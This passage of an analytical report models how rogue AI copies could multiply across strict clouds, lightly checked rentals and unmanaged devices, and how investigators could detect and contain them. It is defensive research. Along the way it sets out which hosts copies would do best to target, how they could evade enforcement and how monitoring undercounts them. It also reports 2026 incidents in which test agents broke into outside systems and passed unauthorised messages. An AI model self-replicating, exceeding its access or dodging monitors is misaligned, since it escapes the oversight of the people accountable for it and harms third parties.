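The reduction principle is also a reason to distrust estimates of *m* from early copies. Suppose that some lineages scatter 40 per cent of their new copies and others 20 per cent, and that copies inherit these rates. In the long run, the lineages that scatter 40 per cent shrink by 6 per cent a generation and those that scatter 20 per cent grow by 22 per cent, so the second group would eventually dominate even if it started with only a few lineages. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman prove a corresponding result for a broad class of genetic models.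 Whether AI copies would inherit such differences is unknown.

### When more mixing raises growth

Karlin's theorem requires the same fraction to scatter from every host type. Suppose half the new copies made on rentals and devices scatter. The spectral radius then rises from 0.79 if all new copies made on strict clouds stay there to 0.83 if they all scatter, because copies spread poorly on strict clouds and some of those that leave reach rentals.

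The copies that do not scatter must also stay where they are. Suppose there are only strict clouds, with an output of 0.45, and rentals, with an output of 1.50, and the software always places a new copy on the other type from its parent, perhaps to avoid detection. The two outputs then alternate, and the growth factor is √(0.45 × 1.50) = 0.82. If new copies instead land on either type with equal chance, the growth factor rises to the plain average of the two outputs, 0.98. Altenberg's "principle of partial control" covers such cases, in which copies are already changing places for another reason and more mixing can increase growth.

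The theorem also assumes that conditions stay constant. Suppose two rental companies alternate every generation between lax and strict checks, so that a copy makes 2.0 new ones at the lax company and 0.4 at the strict one. A lineage confined to either company shrinks by a factor of 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two generations and dies out. A population that spreads evenly over both grows by a factor of (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 every generation.

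Neither company is a niche on average, but together they sustain growth. *Dispersal-induced growth or decay in a time-periodic environment* (2024) studies the reverse case, in which populations die out because they move between places that could each sustain them.

Before relying on Karlin's theorem, an analyst should therefore confirm that the checks and removals on each host type are fairly stable and that copies leave every type at similar rates. If either condition fails, the bounds from the column totals still hold for any single generation's matrix, but the value of 0.36 does not.

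### Choosing what to measure next

A measurement is worth making if some plausible result would put the whole range above or below 1. The rentals' own entry is the best one to measure first. If transfers are anywhere from 0 to 0.3, growth can sustain itself when this entry is above 1 and cannot when it is below about 0.19. The factors estimated earlier put the entry between 0.40 and 3.0, so measuring it could show that growth can sustain itself but could not rule that out.

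Suppose the result is 0.90. The spectral radius then lies between 0.90 and 1.26. Because this range includes 1, the analyst needs information about transfers to determine whether the copies can grow in number. Measuring only one transfer is not enough. If the measured transfer is zero, the others can still sustain growth. If it is 0.3, the others may all be zero, leaving the copies no route back to the type where they started. The next table shows the effect of measuring two transfers at a time.

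| Transfers measured | Range if both are 0 | Range if both are 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Between strict clouds and devices, both directions | 0.90–1.16 | 0.90–1.26 |
| Between strict clouds and rentals, both directions | 0.90–1.12 | 1.02–1.26 |
| Between devices and rentals, both directions | 0.90–1.06 | 1.09–1.26 |
| Onto rentals from the other two types | 0.90 | 0.90–1.26 |
| From rentals to the other two types | 0.90 | 0.90–1.26 |

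Which transfers to measure depends on what the analyst expects to find. High transfers in both directions between devices and rentals would prove that growth can sustain itself. If the analyst suspects that copies rarely reach rentals, measuring arrivals there is better, because low arrivals would rule growth out. The two arrival rates are low enough if each is below about 0.037, since the spectral radius is then below one whatever the other four transfers are. Transfers between strict clouds and devices are not worth measuring, since neither result in the table changes the conclusion.

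A single test may help estimate both arrival rates, because a copy coming from either a strict cloud or a device would have to open an account with a rental company. A copy already on a rental might use its existing account. Suppose the highest estimate of 0.3 assumes that 40 per cent of attempts to open an account succeed. If a controlled test, similar to the identity check in RepliBench, showed that the true rate is below about 5 per cent, both arrival rates would be too low for sustained growth, provided the other factors in the estimate were no higher than assumed.

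If the analyst already knows the outputs, the most useful number is the share of new copies from rentals that stay on rentals. If that share is above two thirds, the rentals' own entry exceeds 1.50 × 2/3 = 1, and rentals are a niche wherever the other copies go. Growth can still occur at a lower share. For example, if all new copies from rentals landed on devices and all new copies from devices landed on rentals, the spectral radius would be √(1.50 × 0.80) = 1.10.

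Bizzotto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a Belgian survey of social contacts. They divided children and adults into more and less sociable halves, which gave four types. The survey recorded how many children and adults each person met, but not how sociable those people were. The possible reproduction numbers covered a wide range, which narrowed when they added the totals by age group. They suggest finding out whether sociable people mainly meet each other. For AI copies, the equivalent question is whether copies on rentals mainly produce more copies on rentals.

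### Putting probabilities on K

When the range includes one, someone who has to make a decision may prefer a probability of growth. The usual way to estimate it is to give each uncertain entry a distribution, draw many random matrices and count how many are supercritical. This requires assumptions about how the entries vary together, which a table of separate ranges does not contain.

Rentals and devices alone, with own entries of 0.90 and 0.60, can sustain growth if the product of the two transfer rates exceeds (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04. Even if each rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, the probability of sustained growth depends on how the two rates are related.

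| Relation between the two transfer rates | Chance that growth can sustain itself |
|---|---|
| One is high exactly when the other is low | 0% |
| Independent | 20% |
| Always equal | 33% |
| The relation most favourable to growth | 56% |

The last figure is an upper limit. Neither rate can exceed 0.3, so the product can exceed 0.04 only if both rates are above 0.133, and each rate has a 56 per cent chance of being above that value. All four rows use the same range and distribution for each rate, so more random draws would not show which row is right.

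Evidence about causes could show how the two transfer rates are related. If both depend mainly on how well the underlying model installs software on unfamiliar machines, they should rise and fall together. If the analyst is instead unsure whether the system is better at breaking into devices or at opening accounts, they might move in opposite directions. An analyst who can defend one of these explanations can model the shared cause directly and get a probability that adds information to the bounds. Without such an explanation, the assumptions support only a range of 0 to 56 per cent, and drawing every entry independently would give a misleadingly precise 20 per cent.

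## Allowing for copies that choose their hosts

Most of the calculations so far hold K fixed, but a system that can set up a copy may also be able to choose the host. If copies start sending more of their attempts to hosts where copies do well, the entries of K change, and a matrix estimated from their earlier behaviour understates how fast they can multiply.

### Capability and choice

In the earlier breakdown of an entry of K, the number of attempts on each host type already reflected this choice. To separate it out, let a copy on type *j* make *a*ⱼ attempts in all and send a share *c*ᵢⱼ of them to type *i*, where each has a chance *s*ᵢ of producing a copy that lasts. The entry is then

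*K*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢⱼ × *a*ⱼ.

The shares *c* describe which hosts copies choose, while the other two terms describe what copies can achieve against the defences on each host type. The running example needs new invented numbers here, because its matrix doesn't show how many attempts each entry is based on.

| Host type | Attempts per copy, *a* | Chance of success per attempt, *s* | Product, *a* × *s* |
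|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clouds | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Lightly checked rentals | 10 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| Unmanaged devices | 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Suppose every copy sends 90 per cent of its attempts to strict clouds, 5 per cent to rentals and 5 per cent to devices, perhaps because it tries whatever machines it comes across.

| New copies on … | made by one copy on a strict cloud | made by one copy on a rental | made by one copy on a device |
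|---|---|---|---|
| strict clouds | 0.270 | 1.350 | 0.675 |
| lightly checked rentals | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| unmanaged devices | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

When all copies split their attempts in the same way, the spectral radius is the average of the products *a* × *s*, weighted by that split: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.37. No block of this matrix can have a larger spectral radius, so a search for niches finds none. But if the same copies sent every attempt to rentals, the rentals' own entry would rise from 0.07 to 10 × 0.14 = 1.40, and the spectral radius would also be 1.40.

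An entry of 0.07 could also come from copies that already send all ten attempts to rentals and succeed 0.7 per cent of the time. Those copies could not improve by aiming better. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to count both failed attempts and new copies on each host type.

Copies can spread even if they choose imperfectly or only some of them choose. Growth passes one when about 63 per cent of all attempts go to rentals, provided the other attempts keep their 18-to-1 split between strict clouds and devices. The spectral radius would still be 1.40 if only the copies already on rentals sent all their attempts there.

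### The best achievable growth

Counting attempts instead of copies makes the upper limit easier to see. An attempt on host type *i* produces *s*ᵢ copies on average, and each makes *a*ᵢ attempts, so one attempt leads to an average of *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ more. No matter how copies distribute their attempts, the number of attempts cannot multiply by more than the largest of these products each generation. Copies reach that maximum, 1.40 here, by directing every attempt at the host type with the largest product.

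To contain the copies whichever hosts they choose, defenders must therefore bring the product below one on every host type the copies can reach. In the example, only rentals have a product above one, and cutting the success rate there by 29 per cent would be enough. Cuts beyond 57 per cent would not slow well-informed copies any further, because devices, at 0.60, would then be the better target. If the product for devices were 1.10 instead, the copies could still reach a growth factor of 1.10 even if every rental company closed.

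Choice also affects whether a single copy starts a lasting line. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, study multi-type branching processes in which a controller picks an action for each individual to maximize or minimize the chance of extinction. One fixed action per type always does as well as choosing at random, remembering past generations or treating individuals of the same type differently. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the best action in the example is to send every attempt to rentals, whatever the founder's host type.

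| Founder's host type | Line lasts, attempts split 90-5-5 | Line lasts, all attempts on rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cloud | 0% | 13% |
| Lightly checked rental | 0% | 51% |
| Unmanaged device | 0% | 30% |

### When success depends on where an attempt comes from

The rule about the largest product assumes that an attempt on a given host type is equally likely to succeed wherever it comes from. Suppose instead that there are two host types, A and B, and that attempts from one to the other are more likely to succeed than attempts within a type. The next table gives the average number of new copies a copy makes if it sends all its attempts to one type.

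| All attempts go to … | from a copy on A | from a copy on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Copies that stay on their own type die out, but copies that always switch grow by a factor of √(1.50 × 1.25) = 1.37 per generation. When copies can choose their hosts, the best achievable growth is the largest geometric mean of the growth factors around any loop of host types, so bringing growth within each type below one is not enough to stop the spread.

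With ten host types, there are ten billion ways to give each type a single destination, so the analyst needs a method that doesn't try them all. One exists for sets of nonnegative matrices in which each column, or each row, is chosen independently from its own list. Blondel and Nesterov (2009), in *Polynomial-time computation of the joint spectral radius*, showed that in such a set, no sequence of different matrices can produce faster long-run growth than repeating the single matrix with the largest spectral radius. Copies that keep changing their choices therefore can't outgrow, in the long run, copies that stick to the best fixed ones.

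This depends on being able to choose each column independently. Suppose that under one rule, each copy on type 2 makes two copies on type 1 and copies on type 1 make none, while a second rule swaps the two types. If the whole population has to follow one rule at a time, growth soon stops under either rule alone, but alternating between them can double the population every generation. If copies on each type can choose separately, a single fixed matrix with the productive column from each rule also doubles the population every generation.

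Protasov (2016), in *Spectral simplex method*, gives an algorithm for finding the best matrix, and Cvetković and Protasov (2018), in *The greedy strategy for optimizing the Perron eigenvalue*, develop a faster version. Both papers choose rows, but swapping rows and columns leaves the spectral radius unchanged. For copies choosing hosts, the steps are:

1. Start with any allowed matrix and calculate the reproductive value of each host type.
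2. For each type, find the option that gives a copy's successors the highest total reproductive value.
3. Switch to the better options and repeat until no type has one.

The spectral simplex method switches one type per round, while the greedy method switches every type that has a better option. If copies in the A and B example start by staying on their own type, the spectral radius is 0.80 and only copies on A have any reproductive value, so copies on B switch to A. The spectral radius is still 0.80, but a copy on B now has 1.56 times the reproductive value of a copy on A. Copies on A therefore switch to B, and the spectral radius rises to 1.37. An analyst who stopped after the first switch because the spectral radius had not risen would have missed this increase.

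Zeros in the matrix cause such stalls, and they can also make the greedy method cycle without finding the best matrix, as Cvetković and Protasov show with a three-type example. They fix this with a rule for choosing an eigenvector when the matrix has several leading ones. The method is usually fast. With 100 types and 100 options for each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible matrices, but the method rarely needs more than five rounds.

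However, they report that no efficient algorithms exist for general sets of matrices. The columns would not be independent if, for example, copies could not tell what type of host they were running on and had to split their attempts the same way everywhere. In the A and B example, the best such split gives a growth factor of only about 1.04.

### When defenders choose too

Defenders can also change K. *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games* (Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues, 2015) analyses games in which one player picks matrices to slow growth and the other picks matrices to speed it up. If both sides' matrices are nonnegative and each row can be chosen independently of the others, each player can play optimally by repeating one matrix, and who commits first doesn't matter. Without such restrictions, some of these games are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can work out their value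 in every case. The paper names the spread of computer viruses as a possible application that nobody had yet explored.

Real defenders usually share a budget, which breaks the independence condition. Suppose two rental companies each have a product of 1.40, and a single investigative team can halve the product at one of them. If copies can see where the team is working, they use the other company and grow by a factor of 1.40. If the team can see where the copies are going, it works there, and their number falls to 0.70 times what it was. Copies that commit to an even split grow by a factor of 1.05 whichever company the team picks. In this model, defenders therefore benefit measurably from keeping enforcement secret and from having good information about attempts.

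### Costs and mistaken beliefs

Attempts on some hosts may take more time or money. If an attempt on a rental takes twice as much as one elsewhere, a copy there can make five attempts instead of ten, and the product falls from 1.40 to 0.70. If it takes 1.4 times as much, the product falls to one.

If attempts use very little of a copy's resources, the limit of 1.40 may be too low, because it assumes that each attempt on one host type means one fewer on another. Copies that could make their full number of attempts on all three types would grow by 0.30 + 1.40 + 0.60 = 2.30. Guan and colleagues argue that the attacker's marginal cost per infection is zero when a worm runs on stolen computing power, although each copy still has limited time.

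Copies may also judge hosts by the wrong measure. In the example, attempts succeed most often on a strict cloud, 15 per cent of the time. Copies that chose hosts by success rate would send every attempt there, and their growth factor would be only 0.30, below the 0.37 they achieve without choosing. Rentals are better only because copies there go on to make more attempts. To recognise this, a copy would have to know how its successors fare, which it could not learn from its own attempts alone.

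A population can still become concentrated on rentals without any copy knowing this, if copies inherit their choice of targets as they inherited scattering rates in the earlier example. Even if lineages that aim only at rentals make just one in a thousand attempts at the start, and the other lineages split theirs 90-5-5, the rental-only lineages should be making most of the attempts by the sixth generation.

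### Crowding and the ideal free distribution

Good hosts may also fill up. Suppose the product for rentals is 1.40 × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction of rentals that copies already occupy. Growth stops when *x* reaches 29 per cent. Even then, copies have no reason to try devices, where the product is at most 0.60.

Ecologists study the same problem in animals choosing where to feed. In Fretwell and Lucas's 1970 model, animals know the quality of every habitat, move at no cost and compete as equals. Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) explain in *The ideal free distribution* that these animals fill the best habitat first, until crowding makes it no better than the second-best. After that both fill together, and every occupied habitat gives the same payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no animal could do better by moving.

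Suppose a second group of rental companies had as many hosts as the first and an uncrowded product of 1.20. Copies would ignore it until they occupied one in seven of the first group's hosts. Both groups would then fill until copies held 29 per cent of the first and 17 per cent of the second. This kind of crowding limits how large the population becomes but does not affect whether growth starts, because the first few copies find the hosts empty.

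Křivan and colleagues stress that this distribution does not maximise the population's average payoff. Copies that shared a goal might coordinate, and would then start using the second group when they held only 7 per cent of the first. In this example, if the number of copies equals one seventh of the hosts in one group, coordination raises the growth factor only slightly, from 1.20 when each copy chooses for itself to 1.23.

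Real animals follow the theory imperfectly. *Dynamical facilitation of the ideal free distribution in nonideal populations* reports that simulations and field tests generally support it. Mann (2021), in *Evolution of heterogeneous perceptual limits and indifference in competitive foraging*, is more critical, citing reanalyses of earlier studies that consistently found fewer animals on the richest patches than the theory predicts. Experiments with people show the same shortfall. Proposed explanations include the drawbacks of moving, unequal competitors and limited perception. For AI copies, a shortfall would matter most if it kept the share of attempts on rentals below 63 per cent.

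In Mann's own model, sharper perception carries a penalty. The population splits into individuals that accept the penalty and can tell the patches apart, and individuals that avoid it and choose at random. Those that choose at random survive because the others crowd the better patch until the two patches are nearly equal. A handful of escaped copies would be too few to crowd any patch, so copies that chose at random would not have this protection.

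### Evidence that AI systems choose hosts this way

Experiments have tested agents' capability far more than their choice of hosts. Air and colleagues told their agents which server to attack. Guan and colleagues' worm made roughly two attempts per machine, so it could try nearly every machine and had little need to be selective. It did treat machines with GPUs differently, but the researchers had designed it to. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. That is good evidence that an agent can adapt to a target it has been given, which raises *s*, but it is little evidence about *c*.

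RepliBench comes closer, since models there could pick rented machines of a suitable size. But choosing hardware that can run a model is much simpler than predicting where its successors will last longest, and nobody has published a test of whether models can predict that.

Scenario writers have mostly assumed that rogue systems will be good at choosing hosts. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional variant of the AI 2027 scenario, imagines about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Nobody has documented anything like the first figure. In the story, many of the systems get past strict customer checks at cloud companies, and some attack targets that are less defended because human criminals ignore them. A cloud provider, or one of its employees, realises that a rogue AI is renting its machines and sells access to the model instead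 of reporting it. Systems that focus on earning money make up 70 per cent of the population, partly because they multiply more efficiently. The scenario is useful for the mechanisms it describes, but it isn't evidence of how often they would occur. An analyst could, for example, represent a provider that profits from hosting a rogue AI as a higher *a* for that host type.

Cybercrime gives some evidence of what happens after a host closes. In November 2008, network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately but was back near its old level within months. Some of the recovery came from rival botnets expanding, so we can't tell from the total how many of McColo's customers found new hosts. Still, the case shows that removing one very productive type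 of host can have a large but temporary effect, even when the people involved take weeks or months to adjust. AI copies might adjust faster, or they might lack the contacts and money that let criminals relocate.

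## Reading data that come only from well-governed platforms

Strict clouds watch for abuse and the other host types mostly do not, so most of the data on AI copies would probably come from the platforms where they spread least. The number of copies there can therefore fall for several generations while the whole population grows.

### A decline that hides growth

The running example starts with 100 copies on strict clouds and one on a lightly checked rental. Investigators find every copy on strict clouds and none elsewhere, so they cannot see the last column.

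| Generation | Copies on strict clouds | Made by copies on strict clouds | Arrived from elsewhere | Share with a local parent | Copies on rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.2 | 99% | 11.2 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 77% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 47% | 22.1 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 31% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 26% | 34.8 |
| 6 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 25% | 43.2 |

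By the fourth generation, the monitored count has fallen every time and is down 93 per cent, but the total number of copies on all host types has been rising since the second generation. A cloud company that had introduced a new check at the start would probably credit the check with the drop in the monitored count.

The count falls because each copy on a strict cloud leaves, on average, only 0.30 successors there. Without arrivals, the original 100 would shrink to 30, 9, 2.7 and 0.8 over four generations. Arrivals from rentals and devices are too few at first to make up for this loss, but by the fourth generation they nearly offset it.

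Most of the hidden growth comes from copies that the investigators had already found. Ten of the 11.2 copies on rentals in the first generation have parents on strict clouds. The 100 founders on strict clouds have the same total reproductive value as 11.6 copies on rentals, so about 92 per cent of the later population descends from them and 8 per cent from the founder on a rental.

### Why the monitored count recovers

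Each copy on a rental makes an average of 0.20 copies on strict clouds, so when the number of copies on rentals grows by 24 per cent a generation, the number of these arrivals does too. Each arrival has only a short line of descendants there, so the strict-cloud population soon grows at the same rate as the arrivals. The same happens on unmanaged devices, and the whole population approaches its stable type mix.

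From then on, the growth rate on strict clouds does not measure how well those clouds control copies. An analyst who began watching in the sixth generation would see the count rise by about 24 per cent each generation and might conclude that the controls had failed, although copies there still replace only 30 per cent of themselves.

### Checking where the parents ran

To tell local spread from arrivals, investigators need to know where each new copy's parent ran. In the example, the share of new copies whose parent ran on a strict cloud falls from 99 per cent towards 24 per cent.

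This share has a simple relation to K. The number of new copies with local parents is the platform's own entry in K times the previous generation's count. Dividing by the new count gives

share with a local parent = own entry / growth factor of the monitored count.

In the fourth generation, the count is 0.965 times the previous one, so the share of new copies with a local parent is 0.30/0.965, or 31 per cent. In the long run, the growth factor is 1.24 and the share is 0.30/1.24, or 24 per cent. If strict clouds were sustaining the population by themselves, nearly every new copy would have a local parent. If the count is steady and the share is 30 per cent, arrivals replace the other 70 per cent of the copies in every generation.

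A low share of copies with local parents shows that copies are coming from elsewhere, but not that they are multiplying there. For example, a developer's faulty system might leak five copies onto strict clouds every generation, with no niche anywhere. Starting from 100, the monitored count would be 35, 15.5, 9.7, 7.9, 7.4 and 7.2 in successive generations, and the share with local parents would fall from 86 to 31 per cent. Through the fourth generation, these figures are similar to those in the example with a niche.

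The number of arrivals distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at five with the leak but rises from 2.8 in the second generation to 7.6 in the sixth with the niche. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, that rise is only about 1.5 standard errors, so investigators could easily fail to tell such a rise from chance variation. With a hundred times as many copies, arrivals would rise from 275 to 763, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

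Successful local controls also lower the share. If strict clouds cut their own entry from 0.30 to 0.10, the share would eventually settle at about 8 per cent instead of 24. Investigators should therefore report the number of arrivals alongside the share.

### Estimating local spread from the share of arrivals

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a virus keeps passing from animals to people. In *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013) use the share of detected patients who caught such a virus from an animal to estimate how well it spreads between people.

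Each chain of infection begins with one patient who caught the virus from an animal. If each patient infects an average of *R* others, and *R* is below one, the average chain has 1/(1 − *R*) patients. The share who caught the virus from animals, *G*, is therefore 1 − *R*, which gives *R* = 1 − *G*. If half the patients caught it from animals, then *R* is 0.5. The formula works even if doctors detect only a small fraction of patients, provided they are equally likely to detect each one.

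That condition fails if finding one patient leads investigators to look for others nearby. With an *R* of 0.7 and a 1 per cent chance of detecting each patient, the average cluster has 3.3 patients, but the average detected cluster has 18.3, because larger clusters are more likely to be detected. Cauchemez and colleagues avoid most of this bias by using only the first patient detected in each cluster.

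They applied the method to H3N2v, a swine flu variant known to have infected 12 people in the United States in 2011. In three of the six clusters, the first detected patient had caught it from pigs, so the estimate of *R* was 0.5. Six clusters are very few, and the upper end of the 95 per cent interval ranged from about 0.8 to above 1, depending on the assumptions. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* reports 309 cases in 2012. Most of those patients had direct or indirect contact with pigs, and there was no evidence of community transmission, which fits an *R* below one.

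The same method works for strict clouds if everything outside them takes the place of the animals. With the 100 founders counted as arrivals, 49.5 of the 175 copies that ran on strict clouds through the sixth generation had local parents. This gives an estimate of 0.28, close to the true entry of 0.30. It is slightly low because the newest copies have not had time to leave successors. The share has to cover all the copies found since the start, because the first generation alone would give 0.99.

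But this estimates only one diagonal entry of K, not the spectral radius. It shows that strict clouds are not a niche. It doesn't show whether any other host type is one. Health officials already knew that pigs carried the flu virus, whereas an analyst of AI copies may still be trying to find out whether any host type plays the pigs' role.

Another example in the same study is closer to the AI case, because the outside source was another human population. Cholera reached the Dominican Republic in 2010 after an epidemic in neighbouring Haiti. Only 3 of the first 59 confirmed Dominican cases were linked to Haiti, which suggested that local transmission was near or above the level needed to sustain itself. The method cannot distinguish an *R* of about 1 from a much higher one.

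### What investigators would have to trace

For each copy used in the estimate, investigators would need to know only whether its immediate parent ran on the same platform. Useful records include which account started the machine, where the weights came from and which remote logins occurred during set-up. Providers would have to keep these records for longer than it usually takes to discover a copy, and at least some providers would have to share them.

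Network addresses alone could mislead investigators. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* reports that Kimwolf's operators sell access to infected home devices as relays for other people's traffic. If a copy on a rented machine used such a relay, it would appear to be running in someone's home.

Some parents will remain unknown. Suppose investigators examine 60 copies and find that 15 had local parents, 30 had parents elsewhere and 15 can't be traced. The share with local parents is then between 25 and 50 per cent. Dropping the untraced copies would give 33 per cent, but this is reliable only if they are as likely as the traced copies to have had local parents. Copies from poorly run platforms are probably harder to trace, so the true share may be nearer 25 per cent.

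Targeted searches also bias the data. Cauchemez and colleagues could not use the 2012 flu data because US health authorities had asked doctors to test ill people with recent exposure to pigs. Similarly, if a cloud company learned of one copy from a rental and then checked only accounts with links to rentals, arrivals would make up too large a share of the copies it found, and it would underestimate its own entry in K.

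### Other warning signs

Arrivals that continue after a platform improves its controls suggest an outside source. If strict clouds removed copies twice as fast from the fourth generation on, each copy there would make half as many new ones. By the sixth generation, there would be 1.1 copies with local parents instead of 2.5, but 7.5 arrivals instead of 7.6.

The arrivals may come from a steady leak rather than a niche, or better detection may be revealing arrivals that investigators used to miss. The type of control also matters, because faster removal does little to reduce arrivals, while stricter identity checks should reduce them even if a niche exists elsewhere.

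Acting at the suspected source gives better evidence. When Chinese authorities closed live-bird markets in 2013, people's risk of H7N9 bird flu fell substantially in the affected regions. *Transmission Potential of Influenza A(H7N9) Virus, China, 2013–2014* (Kucharski, Mills and colleagues, 2015) found that closures in a later wave were much less effective in Guangdong than elsewhere. If arrivals on strict clouds dropped after one rental company shut down its copies, investigators would have good evidence that the arrivals had been coming from that company. If arrivals didn't drop, the company might still be one of several sources.

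Missing generations are another sign of unobserved copies. Copies might carry a record of their ancestry, such as the notes that small models passed to their successors in Zhou and Freeman's experiments. If investigators find a second-generation copy and its sixth-generation descendant, the three copies between them ran somewhere the investigators did not look.

Those intermediate copies might also have run on the monitored platform and escaped detection. If investigators detect 90 per cent of copies there, independently of one another, the chance of missing three particular copies is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Many such gaps would therefore suggest that the missing copies ran on another platform. But detection failures are often related, since one deleted log can hide a whole branch. A person might also have edited the notes or installed a copy by hand, or a faulty counter might have skipped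 numbers.

### How researchers miscounted botnets

All these checks require a reliable count of copies, and botnet researchers have found even counting difficult. They often count infected machines with a sinkhole, a server that receives the connections those machines try to make to their controllers.

Torpig is a program that steals bank details. In 2009, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara registered the internet domains that infected machines were about to contact. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports connections from 1,247,642 network addresses in ten days, but the identifiers that Torpig sent for each machine showed only 182,914 infected machines. The address count was higher because internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, and one machine used 694.

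Even the correct total could mislead, because only about 49,000 of the machines were typically connected at once. The researchers call the total over time the botnet's footprint and the number connected at once its live population. The footprint can't fall, so it can't show whether the live population is shrinking.

Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, tested counting methods on internet measurement devices with permanent identifiers, so they knew the true number. Counting IP addresses overstated that number by 14 per cent over a day, about twofold over a week and fivefold over 28 days. An analyst who compared a one-day count with a 28-day count could report rapid growth in a population that had not changed.

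Counting only addresses active at the same moment avoids this error but requires nearly complete data. When the researchers simulated observing each device in only 30 per cent of hours, the largest simultaneous count in a day was 32 per cent of the true number. Their method, which adjusts for how often each internet provider changes addresses, still gave 95 per cent. None of the methods can separate several infected machines that share one address.

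The Kimwolf botnet shows how a sinkhole count can fall without any machine being cleaned. In December 2025, the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab took over one of the domains Kimwolf used. The laboratory's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports 1.36 million addresses on 3 December and 1.83 million the next day, when somebody else disabled other Kimwolf servers and more devices tried to connect to the laboratory's. Kimwolf's operators then moved their devices to new servers, and the daily count fell to about 200,000. Most of the rise and fall came from devices changing where they connected rather than from a change in the number of infected devices.

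Financial incentives can also distort counts. Giles Hogben, who edited a report on measuring botnets, said that researchers often failed to explain their estimates and had an incentive to publicise inflated ones, because larger threats attracted more funding (eWeek). A cloud company reporting on its own platform might have an incentive to understate its counts.

Counting IP addresses is even less reliable for AI copies than for botnets. One copy spread over 15 television boxes in different homes would have 15 addresses, while several copies in one cloud account might share one. Investigators would do better to identify copies by their accounts, keys or notes, and to compare counts only if they were made with the same method over the same length of time.

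### How long detection took in 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how long AI agents can act without authorisation before anyone works out what they have done. The incidents are evidence only of this delay, because the agents were part of cybersecurity tests that companies had started themselves, and neither set involved a self-sustaining population of copies.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents first sent one another an unauthorised message on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. A monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff decided that the test could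 continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026)). Much of the delay came from failing to connect the evidence, and investigators tracing copies between platforms would face the same problem.

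Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and the company found them on 24 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The models had not copied themselves out of the test environments.

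The first search also missed some relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Even a company with complete logs and a specific question can therefore take more than six months to find a case.

If a generation took a week and the spectral radius stayed at 1.24, a population in its stable type mix would grow about 16-fold in three months. Delays also make recent counts look too low. In the running example, the number of copies on strict clouds rises from 8.3 to 10.1 between the fifth and sixth generations. If investigators had found all the fifth-generation copies but only half of the sixth, they would report a fall from 8.3 to 5.1. They can avoid this by comparing the number of copies found from each generation after the same amount of time.

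### Sampling weak platforms

A larger dataset from strict clouds would do little to correct these errors. Monitoring records are usually a by-product of running a service, and *Slow data public health* notes that the reliability of such data is often only partly documented. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India show that a larger sample can be less accurate. One survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses and did not select respondents randomly, overestimated first-dose vaccination among adults by an average of 37 percentage points. Another, which had about 2,700 responses and was designed to represent the population, overestimated it by an average of 14 points (*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*).

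Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give an equally accurate estimate. *Missing data as data* gives an approximate formula,

*n*ₑ = [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × 1/*r*²,

where *f* is the fraction of the population in the data and *r* is the correlation between being in the data and having the property of interest.

If the running example has a million hosts, of which 90 per cent are strict clouds, 5 per cent rentals and 5 per cent devices, and a hundred times as many copies as in the sixth generation, copies occupy 0.11 per cent of strict clouds, 8.6 per cent of rentals and 1.6 per cent of devices, or 0.61 per cent of all hosts. The correlation between being a strict cloud and having a copy is about −0.19. An estimate of the share of all hosts with copies based on the 900,000 strict clouds would be about as accurate as one based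 on 243 randomly chosen hosts.

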